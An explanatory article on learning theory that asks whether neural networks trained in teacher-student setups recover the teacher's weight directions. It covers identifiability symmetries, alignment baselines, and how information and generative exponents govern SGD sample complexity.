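# Do trained neural networks recover the true directions of their target function?

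## What it means for a network to recover a direction

An artificial neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, its weights, and training sets those weights so that the outputs match a collection of examples. The simplest networks that can discover something about their inputs have one hidden layer. Such a network takes an input x, a list of d numbers, and computes

f(x) = Σ aᵢ σ(wᵢ·x)

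Each term of the sum is one hidden neuron. The neuron multiplies each entry of x by the matching entry of its weight vector wᵢ, adds the products to get the number wᵢ·x, and applies a fixed nonlinear function σ, called the activation, to that number. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The readout weight aᵢ sets how much the neuron contributes to the output.

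The neuron depends on x only through wᵢ·x, so its output can change when x moves along wᵢ but not when x moves at right angles to it. When people say that a network has learned a feature, they often mean that training has turned some wᵢ towards a direction in input space that matters for the task.

The question matters for interpretability, the effort to explain what trained networks compute internally, because one approach analyses a model's weights directly to find the features it has learned (*From Weights to Concepts*, 2026). In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) define a feature by its link to a concept. They warn that single neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts, so reading a neuron's weights as one feature can mislead.

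### A task with a known answer

With real data, nobody knows the target function's true directions, so a network's weights can't be checked against them. Theorists get round this by fixing the weights of one network, the teacher, and using its outputs as the training labels for a second network, the student. The student is trained on the inputs and labels, without access to the teacher's weights. *Generalization performance of narrow one-hidden layer networks in the teacher-student setting* (Pérez Ortiz, Nwemadji and colleagues, 2025) calls this the canonical test bed for theories of generalisation. A student with the same activation as the teacher and at least as many neurons can represent the target exactly, so any failure to find it comes from the data or the training.

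*Teacher Geometry Shapes Learnability in Teacher-Student Networks* (Sandbrink, Martinelli and colleagues, 2026) uses the general version, in which each neuron also has a bias (a constant that shifts wᵢ·x before the activation) and the readout weights can take either sign. Much of the theory drops the biases and sets all readout weights to one, so only the input weights are left to learn. The teacher directions are the vectors vⱼ, where vⱼ is the input weight vector of teacher neuron j rescaled to length one.

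The inputs are usually Gaussian: each of the d coordinates is drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance one. This distribution has no preferred direction, so the inputs alone give no information about the teacher's direction, and any systematic alignment with it must come from the labels.

Training lowers the squared difference between the student's output and the teacher's. The population loss L is the average of this squared difference over the input distribution (many authors put a factor of one half in front). Gradient descent repeatedly computes the slope of the loss with respect to every weight and moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Gradient flow is the limit of infinitely small steps, in which the weights follow a smooth path, dw/dt = −∇L. Theorists like it because a differential equation is easier to analyse than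 a long sequence of steps.

Online training approximates an average over infinitely many inputs by drawing a fresh input at each step and using it only once. The number of steps then equals the number of samples, so a result about training time is also a result about the amount of data. Zhou, Barbier and Goldt (2026), in *Mesoscopic learning dynamics of extensive-width neural networks*, acknowledge that this setup only approximates image classification, where training reuses examples, though it is close to current practice for large language models, whose training uses most inputs only once or twice.

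### Comparing two sets of neurons

The alignment between student neuron i and teacher neuron j is the cosine of the angle between wᵢ and vⱼ. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 at a right angle and −1 when they are opposite. Alignment ignores length, which is appropriate for ReLU because doubling wᵢ and halving aᵢ leaves the network's function unchanged, so the length of wᵢ is not meaningful by itself. With Gaussian inputs, alignment is also the correlation between wᵢ·x and vⱼ·x across inputs, so an alignment of 0.1 means that they share one per cent of their variance.

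The overlap matrix contains the inner products between all the weight vectors, student and teacher. *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape* (Huang, Loureiro and Sarao Mannelli, 2026) splits it into student–student, student–teacher and teacher–teacher blocks. For the ReLU networks studied there, with readouts fixed at one, these blocks fully determine the population loss, and the equations for the points where the gradient vanishes do not depend on the input dimension. The student–teacher block shows whether student neurons align with teacher neurons, but it needs careful interpretation.

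The network's output is a sum over its hidden neurons, so swapping two of them, along with their readouts, leaves f(x) unchanged for every x. Student neuron 1 may match teacher neuron 17, since the loss is the same for every numbering. So before measuring how well the neurons agree, one has to decide which student neuron to compare with which teacher neuron.

Pairing each student neuron with its nearest teacher neuron can match two students to the same teacher and leave another teacher unmatched. A one-to-one matching prevents this. Sandbrink and colleagues score each possible pair by multiplying the inner product of the two input weight vectors by the product of the two readouts, then look for the matching with the highest total score. For 200 neurons there are roughly 10³⁷⁵ possible matchings, too many to try one by one. The Hungarian algorithm, which Harold Kuhn published in 1955, finds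 the best one without trying them all. It converts the scores into a table where lower entries are better, then adjusts whole rows and columns by constants, which doesn't change the ranking of complete matchings, until it can pick one zero from every row with no two in the same column. According to *Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks* (2026), the amount of computation typically grows as the cube of the number of neurons, and the method adapts to networks of unequal size.

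If the activation is an even function, such as squaring, a neuron with weights w behaves exactly like one with weights −w, so the sign of the alignment is meaningless. Zhou and colleagues therefore track both a signed version of the best-matching score and one that squares the overlaps. When the student has more neurons than the teacher, a one-to-one matching leaves some student neurons out. Recovery then means that every teacher direction has at least one closely aligned student neuron.

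### Low error, the right subspace, the right directions

A small example shows how much these can differ. Suppose the input has three coordinates and the teacher is ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂). The teacher's two directions are the first two axes, which span a plane, and the third coordinate doesn't affect the label. *Gradient Descent on Two ReLU Neurons* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) analyses this two-neuron problem for any input dimension and any angle between the teacher's two directions up to a right angle. The weights in the last two rows below come from the paper's formulas, and the errors follow from the standard Gaussian integral for a product of two ReLUs.

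| Student | Weight vectors | Mean squared error | Squared length inside the teacher plane | Alignment with matched teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) | 0 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Copy turned by 45° within the plane | (0.71, 0.71, 0) and (0.71, −0.71, 0) | 0.32 | 100% | 0.71 |
| Both neurons on the bisector | (0.53, 0.53, 0) twice | 0.18 | 100% | 0.71 |
| Tilted out of the plane | (0.52, 0.52, 0.41) and (0.52, 0.52, −0.41) | 0.15 | 77% | 0.62 |

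A student that always outputs zero has an error of 1.32. All four students have much lower errors, but only the first has recovered the teacher's directions.

Among the other three, the ranking by error is the reverse of what one might hope. The tilted student has the lowest error, the worst alignment, and almost a quarter of its squared length in a direction that is irrelevant to the task. The turned copy spans exactly the right plane and has the highest error. Someone who watched only the loss would pick the wrong student as the closest to the truth. (Training doesn't have to end at any of these three. Li and colleagues prove that the last two are saddles, points where the gradient vanishes but a downhill route still exists, and the turned copy isn't even a resting point.)

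The middle case is subspace recovery, where the weights lie in the span of the teacher directions but do not match any one of them. Directional recovery is stronger, since it requires at least one student neuron to match each teacher direction. Ren and Lee (2024) explain in *Learning Orthogonal Multi-Index Models* that it is also valuable, because once the directions are known, what remains is essentially to learn a function of one variable. Sometimes even a perfect fit cannot ensure directional recovery, because some functions have several equivalent sets of directions. If the example used squaring instead of ReLU, the turned copy would compute the teacher's function exactly.

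Perfect recovery is hard to achieve in a finite training run, so theorems often use a weaker standard. Waber, Piccolo and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry-Aware Feature Learning*, define weak directional recovery as the point where some student neuron's alignment with some teacher direction reaches a level that doesn't shrink as d grows. Their weak subspace recovery requires some student neuron to have a fixed share of its squared length inside the teacher subspace. Weak directional recovery implies weak subspace recovery, since an alignment of 0.5 with one teacher direction puts at least a quarter of the neuron's squared length in the subspace. A single neuron can satisfy both definitions, so a theorem about weak recovery may not show that the network has learned most of the teacher.

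### How much alignment chance produces

In three dimensions, a random vector has a root-mean-square alignment of 0.58 with any fixed direction, so the tilted student's alignment of 0.62 is hardly evidence that it recovered the direction. In high dimensions, the same alignment would be overwhelming evidence, because random vectors there are almost always nearly orthogonal. *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres* (Cai, Fan and Jiang, 2013) makes this folklore result precise.

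A random unit vector in d dimensions typically has an alignment of about 1/√d with any given axis, because its squared alignments with d perpendicular axes add up to one, so each averages 1/d. For d = 1000, a typical alignment is about 0.03.

Researchers compare a student neuron with the teacher neuron it matches best, rather than one picked in advance, and the best of many random alignments is higher than a typical one. Zhang (2015), in *Spherical Cap Packing Asymptotics and Rank-Extreme Detection*, proved that the largest alignment, ignoring sign, between a random unit vector and k fixed ones stays below √(1 − k^(−2/(d−1))) with high probability when k and d are large, wherever the fixed vectors lie. When d is much larger than ln k, this bound is close to √(2 ln k / d). With 200 teacher neurons and d = 1000, it is about 0.10.

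So a best alignment of 0.09 in such a network is what an untrained neuron would produce. An alignment of 0.3 is more than nine times the typical chance value and can't plausibly be luck, although it still leaves 91 per cent of the neuron's squared length in other directions. Zhou and colleagues use this kind of threshold in their histograms, marking the overlaps that exceed the largest value expected from k random ones. Their simulated network has 200 neurons and only 50 input dimensions, for which the formula gives 0.46, so an alignment of 0.3 would not be evidence of recovery there, as it would be at d = 1000.

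The threshold also depends on how the search was done. Finding the largest entry in a table of 200 students by 200 teachers means searching 40,000 numbers, which raises the threshold from 0.10 to about 0.15. The Hungarian algorithm also picks out large entries. The safest baseline is the result of running the same matching on random students of the same size.

A student may also find the subspace spanned by the teacher directions without finding any individual direction. Suppose the 200 teacher directions are mutually perpendicular and a student neuron points in a random direction within their span. Because the neuron behaves like a random vector in 200 dimensions rather than 1000, its typical alignment with a teacher direction is 0.07, and its highest alignment with any of them is about 0.23. An observed best alignment of 0.2 would therefore be good evidence that training has found something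 about the teacher, but no evidence that it has found an individual direction.

### Splitting a function by degree

Whether training gets past the subspace depends largely on the shape of the activation, and the standard tool for describing that shape is the Hermite expansion. It writes a function of a Gaussian variable z as a sum of polynomials of rising degree, much as a Fourier series writes a periodic function as a sum of waves. The first three polynomials are

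He₀(z) = 1, He₁(z) = z, He₂(z) = z² − 1

The Hermite polynomials Heₙ are orthogonal: the product of any two different ones averages to zero over Gaussian z. Zhou and colleagues write the expansion as σ(z) = Σ (μₙ/n!) Heₙ(z), where the coefficient μₙ is the average of σ(z)Heₙ(z). Other papers rescale the polynomials, so their coefficients differ. For ReLU, *Statistical mechanics of extensive-width Bayesian neural networks near interpolation* (2025) lists μ₀ = 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.40, μ₁ = 1/2, μ₂ ≈ 0.40, μ₃ = 0 and μ₄ ≈ −0.40. The information exponent is the lowest degree above zero with a non-zero coefficient, which is 1 for ReLU.

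Because the terms are orthogonal, degree n contributes μₙ²/n! to the average of σ². For ReLU, degree one accounts for 73 per cent of the variance of a neuron's output, degree two for another 23 per cent, and all higher degrees together for a little over 3 per cent.

The expansion also shows how alignment enters the loss. If w and v have length one and alignment m, then the average of σ(w·x)σ(v·x) is

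Σ (μₙ²/n!) mⁿ

The degree-k term scales with the k-th power of the alignment m. At the chance alignment for d = 1000, m ≈ 0.03, the degree-one term is about 0.008, the degree-two term is about 0.00008, and the degree-four term is roughly a million times smaller than the degree-one term. An untrained ReLU student therefore receives a signal that is almost entirely of degree one, with a little of degree two. With several perpendicular teacher neurons, the degree-one term depends only on the sum of their directions, and the degree-two term only on the subspace they span. The information that separates one teacher direction from another is in the higher degrees, which make up the remaining 3 per cent.

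## Functions that do not determine their directions

The squaring activation, σ(z) = z², has no terms above degree two, so it lacks the part of the signal that separates one teacher direction from another. Take a teacher with two squaring neurons that point along the first two axes. A little algebra splits its output in a second way:

x₁² + x₂² = ((x₁ + x₂)/√2)² + ((x₁ − x₂)/√2)²

The right-hand side is a student whose neurons lie at 45° to the axes. Each neuron has an alignment of 0.71, ignoring sign, with both teacher directions. The student's error is still zero on every input, so more data wouldn't help it recover those directions. Rotating the pair of neurons by any angle within the plane gives another student with zero error.

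### Rotations among squaring neurons

To see how far this goes, stack the k weight vectors as the rows of a matrix W. If every readout equals one, the network computes

f(x) = Σ (wᵢ·x)² = xᵀ(WᵀW)x

The weights enter only through the d × d matrix WᵀW. The function fixes that matrix completely: the output at the unit vector eᵢ is its i-th diagonal entry, and the output at eᵢ + eⱼ then gives the entry in row i and column j. But many different W share the same WᵀW. Let Q be a k × k rotation or reflection, which means that QᵀQ = I. Then

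(QW)ᵀ(QW) = WᵀQᵀQW = WᵀW

so QW computes the same function as W. No other k-neuron student does, because WᵀW lists the inner products between the columns of W, and two sets of vectors with the same inner products can differ only by a rotation or reflection.

The rotation mixes the neurons and does not change the input space. Row i of QW is Σⱼ Qᵢⱼwⱼ, a weighted sum of the teacher neurons. These sums span the same subspace as the teacher neurons, so zero error guarantees that the student recovers the subspace, but not the individual directions. With 200 linearly independent neurons, Q has 200 × 199 / 2 = 19,900 free angles. If the teacher neurons are also perpendicular and equally long, a random Q gives each student neuron a random direction within their span, so its best alignment with any teacher direction is no higher than expected by chance in that subspace.

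Even when the teacher neurons have different lengths, the function may not determine their directions. The teacher 4x₁² + x₂² has neurons (2, 0) and (0, 1), but a student with neurons (√2, 1/√2) and (√2, −1/√2) matches it exactly. Someone who knew in advance that the true neurons were perpendicular could find their directions as the eigenvectors of WᵀW, but the student is trained without that information.

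Adding a linear term helps only a little unless the network is very small. With σ(z) = z² + z, the function also fixes the sum of the weight vectors, so Q must leave the vector (1, 1, …, 1) unchanged. For two neurons, Q can then only be the identity or the swap, so the directions are identifiable. For 200 neurons, the number of free angles only falls from 19,900 to 19,701. A cubic activation helps much more. If the neurons in the first example cubed their inputs, the student at 45° would compute 0.71x₁³ + 2.12x₁x₂² instead of x₁³ + x₂³, so its error would not be zero.

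The symmetry also matters for activations with higher-degree terms, because wide networks first learn the linear and quadratic parts of the teacher. Zhou, Barbier and Goldt describe the weights at that stage as correct only up to a rotation.

### ReLU neurons that sum to zero

ReLU has terms above degree two, but they are all even, because ReLU(z) = z/2 + |z|/2 and |z| is the same for z and −z. Only the linear term z/2 distinguishes a direction from its opposite. In a network whose readouts all equal one, the linear terms add up to ½(Σvⱼ)·x, where vⱼ are the teacher's weight vectors. If these vectors sum to zero, the linear terms cancel and the information about sign is lost.

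Zhou, Ge and Jin (2021), in *A Local Convergence Theory for Mildly Over-Parameterized Two-Layer Neural Network*, build their counterexample this way. Their student consists of the negatives of the teacher's neurons. Since ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z, the difference between teacher and student is

Σ ReLU(vⱼ·x) − Σ ReLU(−vⱼ·x) = (Σvⱼ)·x = 0

The simplest case with unit vectors spread over a plane has three teacher neurons at 120° to one another: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The student neurons point in the opposite directions: (−1, 0), (0.5, −0.87) and (0.5, 0.87). At the input (1, 0), the first teacher neuron outputs 1 and the other two output 0. In the student, the first neuron outputs 0 and the other two output 0.5 each, so the total is also 1. The two networks agree at every other input too. However, each student neuron is 60° from the nearest teacher neurons, so its best alignment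 is 0.5.

This failure is milder than the quadratic one. Every student neuron lies on the same line as a teacher neuron, so recovery is perfect up to sign. But the sign matters for a ReLU neuron, because the student neuron is active on exactly the half of the inputs where the matching teacher neuron is inactive. A description of what the student neuron responds to would therefore be the opposite of what the teacher neuron responds to.

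The cancelling neurons can be a small part of a larger network, and they can have biases. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *A Complete Symmetry Classification of Shallow ReLU Networks*, gives an example with the weight vectors (1, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1):

ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 2) + ReLU(−x₁ − 1) + ReLU(−x₂ − 1) − 6

Reversing the sign of everything inside the three ReLUs and changing the final constant to −10 gives the same function. *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks* (Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick, 2023) includes a lemma whose geometric conditions were supposed to guarantee uniqueness. This example satisfies those conditions, so they are too weak to guarantee it.

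It is a coincidence if the teacher vectors sum to exactly zero, but a sum close to zero can also cause trouble in practice. If the vectors add up to a small vector s, the student made of their negatives differs from the teacher by s·x, and its mean squared error on Gaussian inputs is |s|². If one of the three vectors at 120° is a tenth longer, the student with all three signs wrong has an error of 0.01. The variance of the teacher's output is about 0.42, so this student explains roughly 98 per cent of it.

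### When the function does fix the directions

Héctor Sussmann proved in 1992 that if two irreducible one-hidden-layer networks with the S-shaped activation tanh compute the same function, they have the same number of neurons and differ only in the order of the neurons and in sign flips. Bioli, Gonnella and colleagues (2026), in *Irreducible shallow tanh neural networks are a manifold*, restate this result and call a network irreducible if no neuron has all-zero input weights or a zero readout, and no two neurons have the same input weights and bias up to a common sign. Removing or merging neurons in such a network would change the function. A sign flip reverses a neuron's input weights, bias and readout together, which leaves the function unchanged because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z). If every readout is fixed at one, the function also determines the signs.

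The theorem also implies that a tanh student with more neurons than an irreducible teacher can reach zero error only if some of its neurons are redundant. Removing or merging the redundant neurons must leave the teacher's neurons. So each teacher neuron has at least one student neuron that matches it exactly, up to sign, while the redundant neurons may point anywhere.

Training never reaches an error of exactly zero. Bioli and colleagues partly address this by proving that when a sequence of tanh networks approaches an irreducible function with the same number of neurons, the weights stay bounded. Together with uniqueness, this implies that the weights converge to the target's, up to order and sign. The theorem gives no rate of convergence, so it can't be used to calculate how small the error must be for the alignment to exceed, for example, 0.9.

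A ReLU network's function has a crease along each hyperplane wⱼ·x + bⱼ = 0, where its slope jumps by aⱼwⱼ. Dereich and Kassing (2021), in *On minimal representations of shallow ReLU networks*, prove that the function determines the position of every crease and the size of the jump, but not always the side on which the neuron is active. With n creases there are 2ⁿ ways to choose the sides, and an n-neuron network can use only those for which the linear terms left over from switching sides cancel. In the example at 120°, the only two of the eight choices that work are the teacher's own and its complete reversal.

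Petzka, Trimmel and Sminchisescu (2020), in *Notes on the Symmetries of 2-Layer ReLU-Networks*, turn this into a uniqueness theorem. After the removal of idle and duplicate neurons, it requires that

- no two neurons share a hyperplane, and
- no non-empty group of neurons has vectors aⱼwⱼ that sum to zero.

Two networks that satisfy these conditions and compute the same function differ only in the order of their neurons and in offsetting rescalings of each neuron's input and output weights. Ramakrishnan shows that the exceptions lie within the solutions of finitely many polynomial equations, so a teacher with random Gaussian weights has identifiable directions with probability one.

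It is important that the student satisfies the conditions too. If readouts can have either sign, two spare neurons are enough to break uniqueness for a perfectly ordinary teacher:

ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) = ReLU(−x₁) + ReLU(−x₂) + ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(−x₁ − x₂)

The four-neuron student on the right has zero error, and none of its neurons has an alignment above 0.71 with either teacher direction. Its last two neurons share a hyperplane, which the theorem forbids. (Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, counts against this student, but not against a rotated quadratic student or a reversed zero-sum one, whose weights are the same size as the teacher's.)

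Zhou, Ge and Jin avoid the problem by using the absolute value as the activation and only non-negative readouts. Each neuron then adds an upward crease, and upward creases can't cancel each other. So at zero error, every student neuron lies along a teacher direction, up to sign, however many student neurons there are.

Deeper ReLU networks have more ways to leave their directions undetermined. A neuron in a later layer receives only non-negative inputs, so if all its weights are positive and its bias isn't negative, it is always active and acts as a linear function. Petzka and colleagues point out that two such neurons can be blended without changing the function, much like squaring neurons. They never saw this happen in a simple network trained on handwritten digits, where about half of each neuron's incoming weights were negative. Still, experiments by Grigsby and colleagues on untrained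 networks suggest that extra symmetries become more common with depth and rarer with width and input dimension. Grillo and Montúfar (2026) prove in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* that every architecture with at least two inputs and at least two neurons in each hidden layer has a whole region of weights that the function determines. They also construct regions where the function doesn't determine the weights, even though no neuron can be removed.

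### Finding the directions from finitely many outputs

These uniqueness theorems assume that someone knows the function on an entire region of inputs. Fornasier, Klock and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient identification of wide shallow neural networks with biases*, give an algorithm that needs only finitely many outputs. It uses the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the network with respect to its inputs:

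∇²f(x) = Σ σ″(wⱼ·x + bⱼ) wⱼwⱼᵀ

Each Hessian is a weighted sum of the same k matrices wⱼwⱼᵀ, with weights that depend on x. The algorithm estimates Hessians at many random inputs, computes the space they span, and searches that space for matrices of the form uuᵀ. These give the teacher directions up to sign, and the algorithm finds the signs and biases afterwards. This approach fails for squaring because σ″ is constant, so every Hessian equals 2WᵀW and Hessians at other inputs add no information.

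With high probability, the algorithm recovers all the weights and biases of a teacher with d inputs and k neurons from a number of queries of order d k² log²k, and more accurate derivatives make the error in the directions as small as desired. This guarantee requires the teacher's weight vectors to be random unit vectors and its readouts to all equal one. There must be at least as many neurons as inputs, with k log²k no larger than a constant times d². The activation must have three bounded derivatives, and its second derivative must be strictly increasing or strictly decreasing over the range of the biases. Tanh qualifies for biases up to about 0.6 in size and the logistic sigmoid up to about 1.5, but ReLU and squaring don't qualify. The Hessians must also vary enough to span all k matrices. The algorithm must know k and the activation, and be able to query the teacher's noiseless output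 at any input.

A student trained by gradient descent has none of these advantages. The theorem shows that a finite set of outputs can contain enough information to determine the directions, but not whether ordinary training would find them. In experiments, Fornasier and colleagues recovered networks with up to about d²/2 neurons. Around that width, the matrices wⱼwⱼᵀ span all symmetric matrices, so every direction passes the search and the method can no longer tell which ones are true.

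### A test for a given target

For a teacher with one hidden layer and known weights, the results above give a short procedure.

1. Remove every neuron with zero input weights or a zero readout, and merge duplicates.
2. If the activation is tanh or the logistic sigmoid, the directions are identifiable up to sign.
3. If the activation is squaring and the readouts are equal, the direction of a single neuron is identifiable up to sign. Two or more neurons that aren't parallel fail.
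4. If the activation is ReLU, compute the rank of the matrix whose rows are aⱼwⱼ. If the rank equals the number of neurons, no group can sum to zero and no two neurons can share a hyperplane, so the directions are identifiable among networks that meet the conditions of Petzka and colleagues.
5. If the rank is lower, check for shared hyperplanes and then look for a group that sums to zero.

The last step is easy for three neurons, which form only seven groups, but 200 neurons form about 10⁶⁰, too many to check. A ReLU network with more neurons than inputs always reaches this step. Unless its weights have some special structure, the practical option is to rely on Ramakrishnan's result that random weights almost never fail. The teacher ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) has rank two and passes at step 4. The three neurons at 120° also have rank two, but they would need rank three to pass there, and they fail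 the last step because the group of all three sums to zero.

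## One neuron learning one direction

A teacher with a single ReLU, tanh or squaring neuron passes the test above because its function determines its direction, except possibly for the sign. This doesn't guarantee that training will find that direction.

Statisticians call y = g(v·x) a single-index model, where v is a vector of length one. The student is one neuron σ(w·x), and training rescales w to length one after every step. Only the direction of w is left to learn, and the alignment u = w·v measures progress. As before, u starts at about 1/√d when w is initialized at random.

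### An equation for the alignment

Because w has length one, w·x is a standard normal variable whichever way w points, so the average of σ(w·x)² never changes. Neither does the average of g(v·x)². Only the cross term in the squared error depends on u, through the same kind of power series as before. Half the mean squared error is therefore

L(u) = constant − Σ cₙuⁿ, with cₙ = μₙ(σ)μₙ(g)/n!

where μₙ(σ) and μₙ(g) are the degree-n coefficients of the student's activation and of the target.

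The loss depends on w only through w·v, so its gradient always lies along v. Gradient flow follows that gradient after removing the part that would change the length of w:

dw/dt = (Σ n cₙuⁿ⁻¹)(v − uw)

Taking the inner product of both sides with v gives

du/dt = (Σ n cₙuⁿ⁻¹)(1 − u²)

The terms below the information exponent p vanish, because g has no such terms. While u is small, the lowest remaining power dominates, which leaves

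du/dt ≈ p c u^(p−1)(1 − u²)

with c short for the coefficient of degree p. Şimşek, Bendjeddou and Hsu (2025), in *Learning Gaussian Multi-Index Models with Gradient Flow*, derive the general version, for targets with several directions.

So the average gradient always lies on the right line, but it can be very small. For p = 1, the factor u^(p−1) equals 1 and the neuron turns towards v immediately. For p = 3 and u = 0.01, the factor is only 0.0001.

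### The long search

Suppose p = 3 and c = 1. The equation is then exact if teacher and student both use the activation (z³ − 3z)/√6, which has no other Hermite terms. Integrating du/dt = 3u²(1 − u²) gives the time needed to go from u₀ to u:

t = ⅓ [1/u₀ − 1/u + artanh(u) − artanh(u₀)]

In 10,000 dimensions a typical start is u₀ = 0.01, so the first term in the bracket is 100, much larger than the rest. The neuron takes 16.7 time units to get from 0.01 to 0.02. It reaches 0.1 at time 30.0 and 0.5 at time 32.8, so the search takes about 33 units. Going from 0.5 to 0.99 takes only 1.0 more.

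The loss barely changes during this progress. In the example it equals 1 − u³, so at time 30, when the alignment has grown tenfold, the loss has fallen by only 0.1%. A plot of the loss would look flat for almost nine tenths of the run and then drop sharply.

With a million dimensions, the start is u₀ = 0.001 and the search takes 333 units, ten times as long. The last stretch, from 0.5 to 0.99, still takes 1.0 unit because nothing in it depends on d.

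In *Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference*, Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath (2020) call these two stages the search phase and the descent phase, with weak recovery as the boundary. Their theorems show that the information exponent determines how long the search phase lasts. The times in this table come from the equation above with c = 1. The last column gives their sample thresholds for online training, up to logarithmic factors in some rows.

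| Information exponent | Example target | Time to reach u = 0.5, d = 10,000 | Same, d = 1,000,000 | Growth of search time | Samples for online training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ReLU, x³ | 0.54 | 0.55 | constant | d |
| 2 | x², absolute value | 2.0 | 3.2 | log d | d log d |
| 3 | x³ − 3x | 33 | 333 | √d | d² |
| 4 | x² exp(−x²) | 1,250 | 125,000 | d | d³ |

The search time grows as log d for p = 2 and as d^(p/2−1) for p ≥ 3. Şimşek and colleagues prove that these times are necessary and sufficient. The example in the last row comes from *Improved high-dimensional estimation with Langevin dynamics and stochastic weight averaging* (2026). Its degree-two coefficient cancels exactly, which raises the exponent p to 4.

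Targets that look alike can belong in different rows. The cubic x³ has exponent 1 because it equals (x³ − 3x) + 3x, and the neuron can use the linear part to find v. Subtracting 3x removes that linear part. Ben Arous and colleagues trained on both targets with the same inputs and the same hidden direction, and changing only the activation greatly changed the time needed.

All these times assume that u starts above zero, and half of all random starts don't. If p = 1, the neuron still turns towards v. If p is even, u^(p−1) has the same sign as u, so the neuron moves towards −v, which is just as good when the target is an even function. If p = 3, du/dt is positive on both sides of zero, so a neuron that starts at u = −0.01 moves up towards zero, slows as it approaches and never crosses. Ben Arous and colleagues restrict their theorems to starts with u above zero for this reason.

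The coefficient c must also be positive. It always is when the student and teacher have the same activation, because cₙ is then μₙ²/n!. If the activations differ, recovery can stop partway or never begin. In one example from Ben Arous and colleagues, c₂ = 1 and c₄ = −1, so the loss is u⁴ − u² plus a constant, which has its minimum at u = 0.71. The neuron achieves weak recovery quickly and then stays at 45° to the true direction. If c₂ is negative instead, u = 0 is a local minimum, and online training doesn't escape it in time polynomial in d.

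### Why fresh examples are so expensive

Online training, also called online stochastic gradient descent (SGD), can only estimate the average gradient. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) briefly argue in *Can Neural Networks Achieve Optimal Computational-statistical Tradeoff?* that this limits online training when p is at least 3.

The downhill step from a single training example is roughly proportional to yσ′(w·x)x. Its length is about √d, since x has d entries of size about one. Its average component along v is of order u^(p−1), which is d^(−(p−1)/2) at a random start. Dividing this component by the length and squaring gives a squared alignment with v of about d^(−p). Averaging the steps from n examples multiplies the squared alignment by n, so it exceeds the chance level of 1/d only when n is larger than d^(p−1).

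For p = 3 and d = 10,000, one step has an alignment with v of about 0.000001, compared with 0.01 for a random vector. Averaging away the noise takes on the order of 100 million examples.

Ben Arous and colleagues prove that for p ≥ 3 the threshold is d^(p−1) examples, up to logarithmic factors. With far fewer examples, the alignment stays near zero throughout training. Once the neuron has left the search phase, it can complete the descent phase with a number of examples proportional to d, whatever the exponent. For any exponent of 2 or more, the share of the data used in the descent phase therefore approaches zero as d grows.

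In their simulations in 3,000 dimensions, they started the neuron at random and gave it 300,000 examples for x² and 90 million for x³ − 3x. Almost all of the data went into the search in both cases. For either target, 1.5 million examples were enough when the neuron started at an alignment of 0.5.

*Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries* (2026) points out that these thresholds apply to training that uses a small learning rate, at most of order d^(−p/2) for p ≥ 2, and rescales the weights to a fixed length.

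### Using an example twice

Dandi, Troiani and colleagues (2024), in *The Benefits of Reusing Batches for Gradient Descent in Two-Layer Networks*, trained a ReLU neuron on the target He₃(v·x) = (v·x)³ − 3v·x. The inputs had 5,000 dimensions, and each batch had 15,000 examples. With a new batch at every step, the neuron learned nothing. When they reused the same batch, the neuron was clearly aligned with v after two steps.

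Using a ReLU student slightly exaggerates the contrast between fresh and reused batches. ReLU has no degree-three term, so c is zero and fresh batches carry no usable signal about this target at any sample size. But reuse does have an advantage, because even a student with the teacher's own activation would need about d² fresh examples, compared with a number proportional to d with reuse.

It comes from an effect that the first step leaves on the second. Write z for w·x. A first step with learning rate η adds ηyσ′(z)x to w, so on the same example the neuron's input shifts by ηyσ′(z)|x|², and |x|² is about d. The second step is then proportional to

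yσ′(z + ηd·yσ′(z))x ≈ yσ′(z)x + ηd·y²σ′(z)σ″(z)x + …

The first term is the ordinary one, and the second contains y², as if someone had squared the labels before training. The y² would not appear with a new example, because the earlier shift does not depend on the new label.

Squaring or cubing the labels can make the target much easier to learn. The square of He₃ is He₆ + 9He₄ + 18He₂ + 6, which has information exponent 2 instead of 3. The Hermite expansion of the cube of He₃ has a linear term, so the cube has information exponent 1.

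*Computational-Statistical Gaps in Gaussian Single-Index Models* (Damian, Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues, 2024) defines the generative exponent p* of a target as the lowest information exponent that any finite-variance transformation of the labels can achieve. It can't exceed the target's information exponent, since leaving the labels unchanged counts as a transformation. For a polynomial of any degree, p* is 2 if the polynomial is even and 1 otherwise. An even target can't have a generative exponent below 2 because v·x and −v·x produce the same label, so no function of the label correlates with v·x.

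Some targets stay hard under every transformation. For x² exp(−x²), both exponents are 4, and Damian and colleagues construct smooth targets with any given generative exponent. The table below gives the number of examples needed, up to constants and logarithmic factors.

| Method | x³ − 3x (p = 3, p* = 1) | x² (p = 2, p* = 2) | x² exp(−x²) (p = 4, p* = 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online SGD | d² | d | d³ |
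| SGD that uses each batch twice | d | d | d³ |
| Best efficient method | d | d | d² |

The last row follows the rule d^(p*/2), or d if that is larger. Damian and colleagues prove that no fast algorithm can beat this rate if it uses the data only through noisy averages of functions of x and y, and they give a fast algorithm that matches it. Trying every direction would need only about d examples for any target, but an impossible amount of computation. Chen and colleagues reach the same rate by training a two-layer network with a gradient method that transforms the labels and perturbs the weights. In their experiment on x² exp(−x²), the number of examples needed grew roughly as d², as the rule predicts.

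Reuse only helps if the first step is large enough. In the expansion above, the y² term is multiplied by ηd, so a learning rate far below 1/d makes it negligible. Tsiolis, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2025), in *From Information to Generative Exponent*, prove that the required number of samples falls continuously from d^(p−1) to the generative-exponent rate as the learning rate rises past a threshold.

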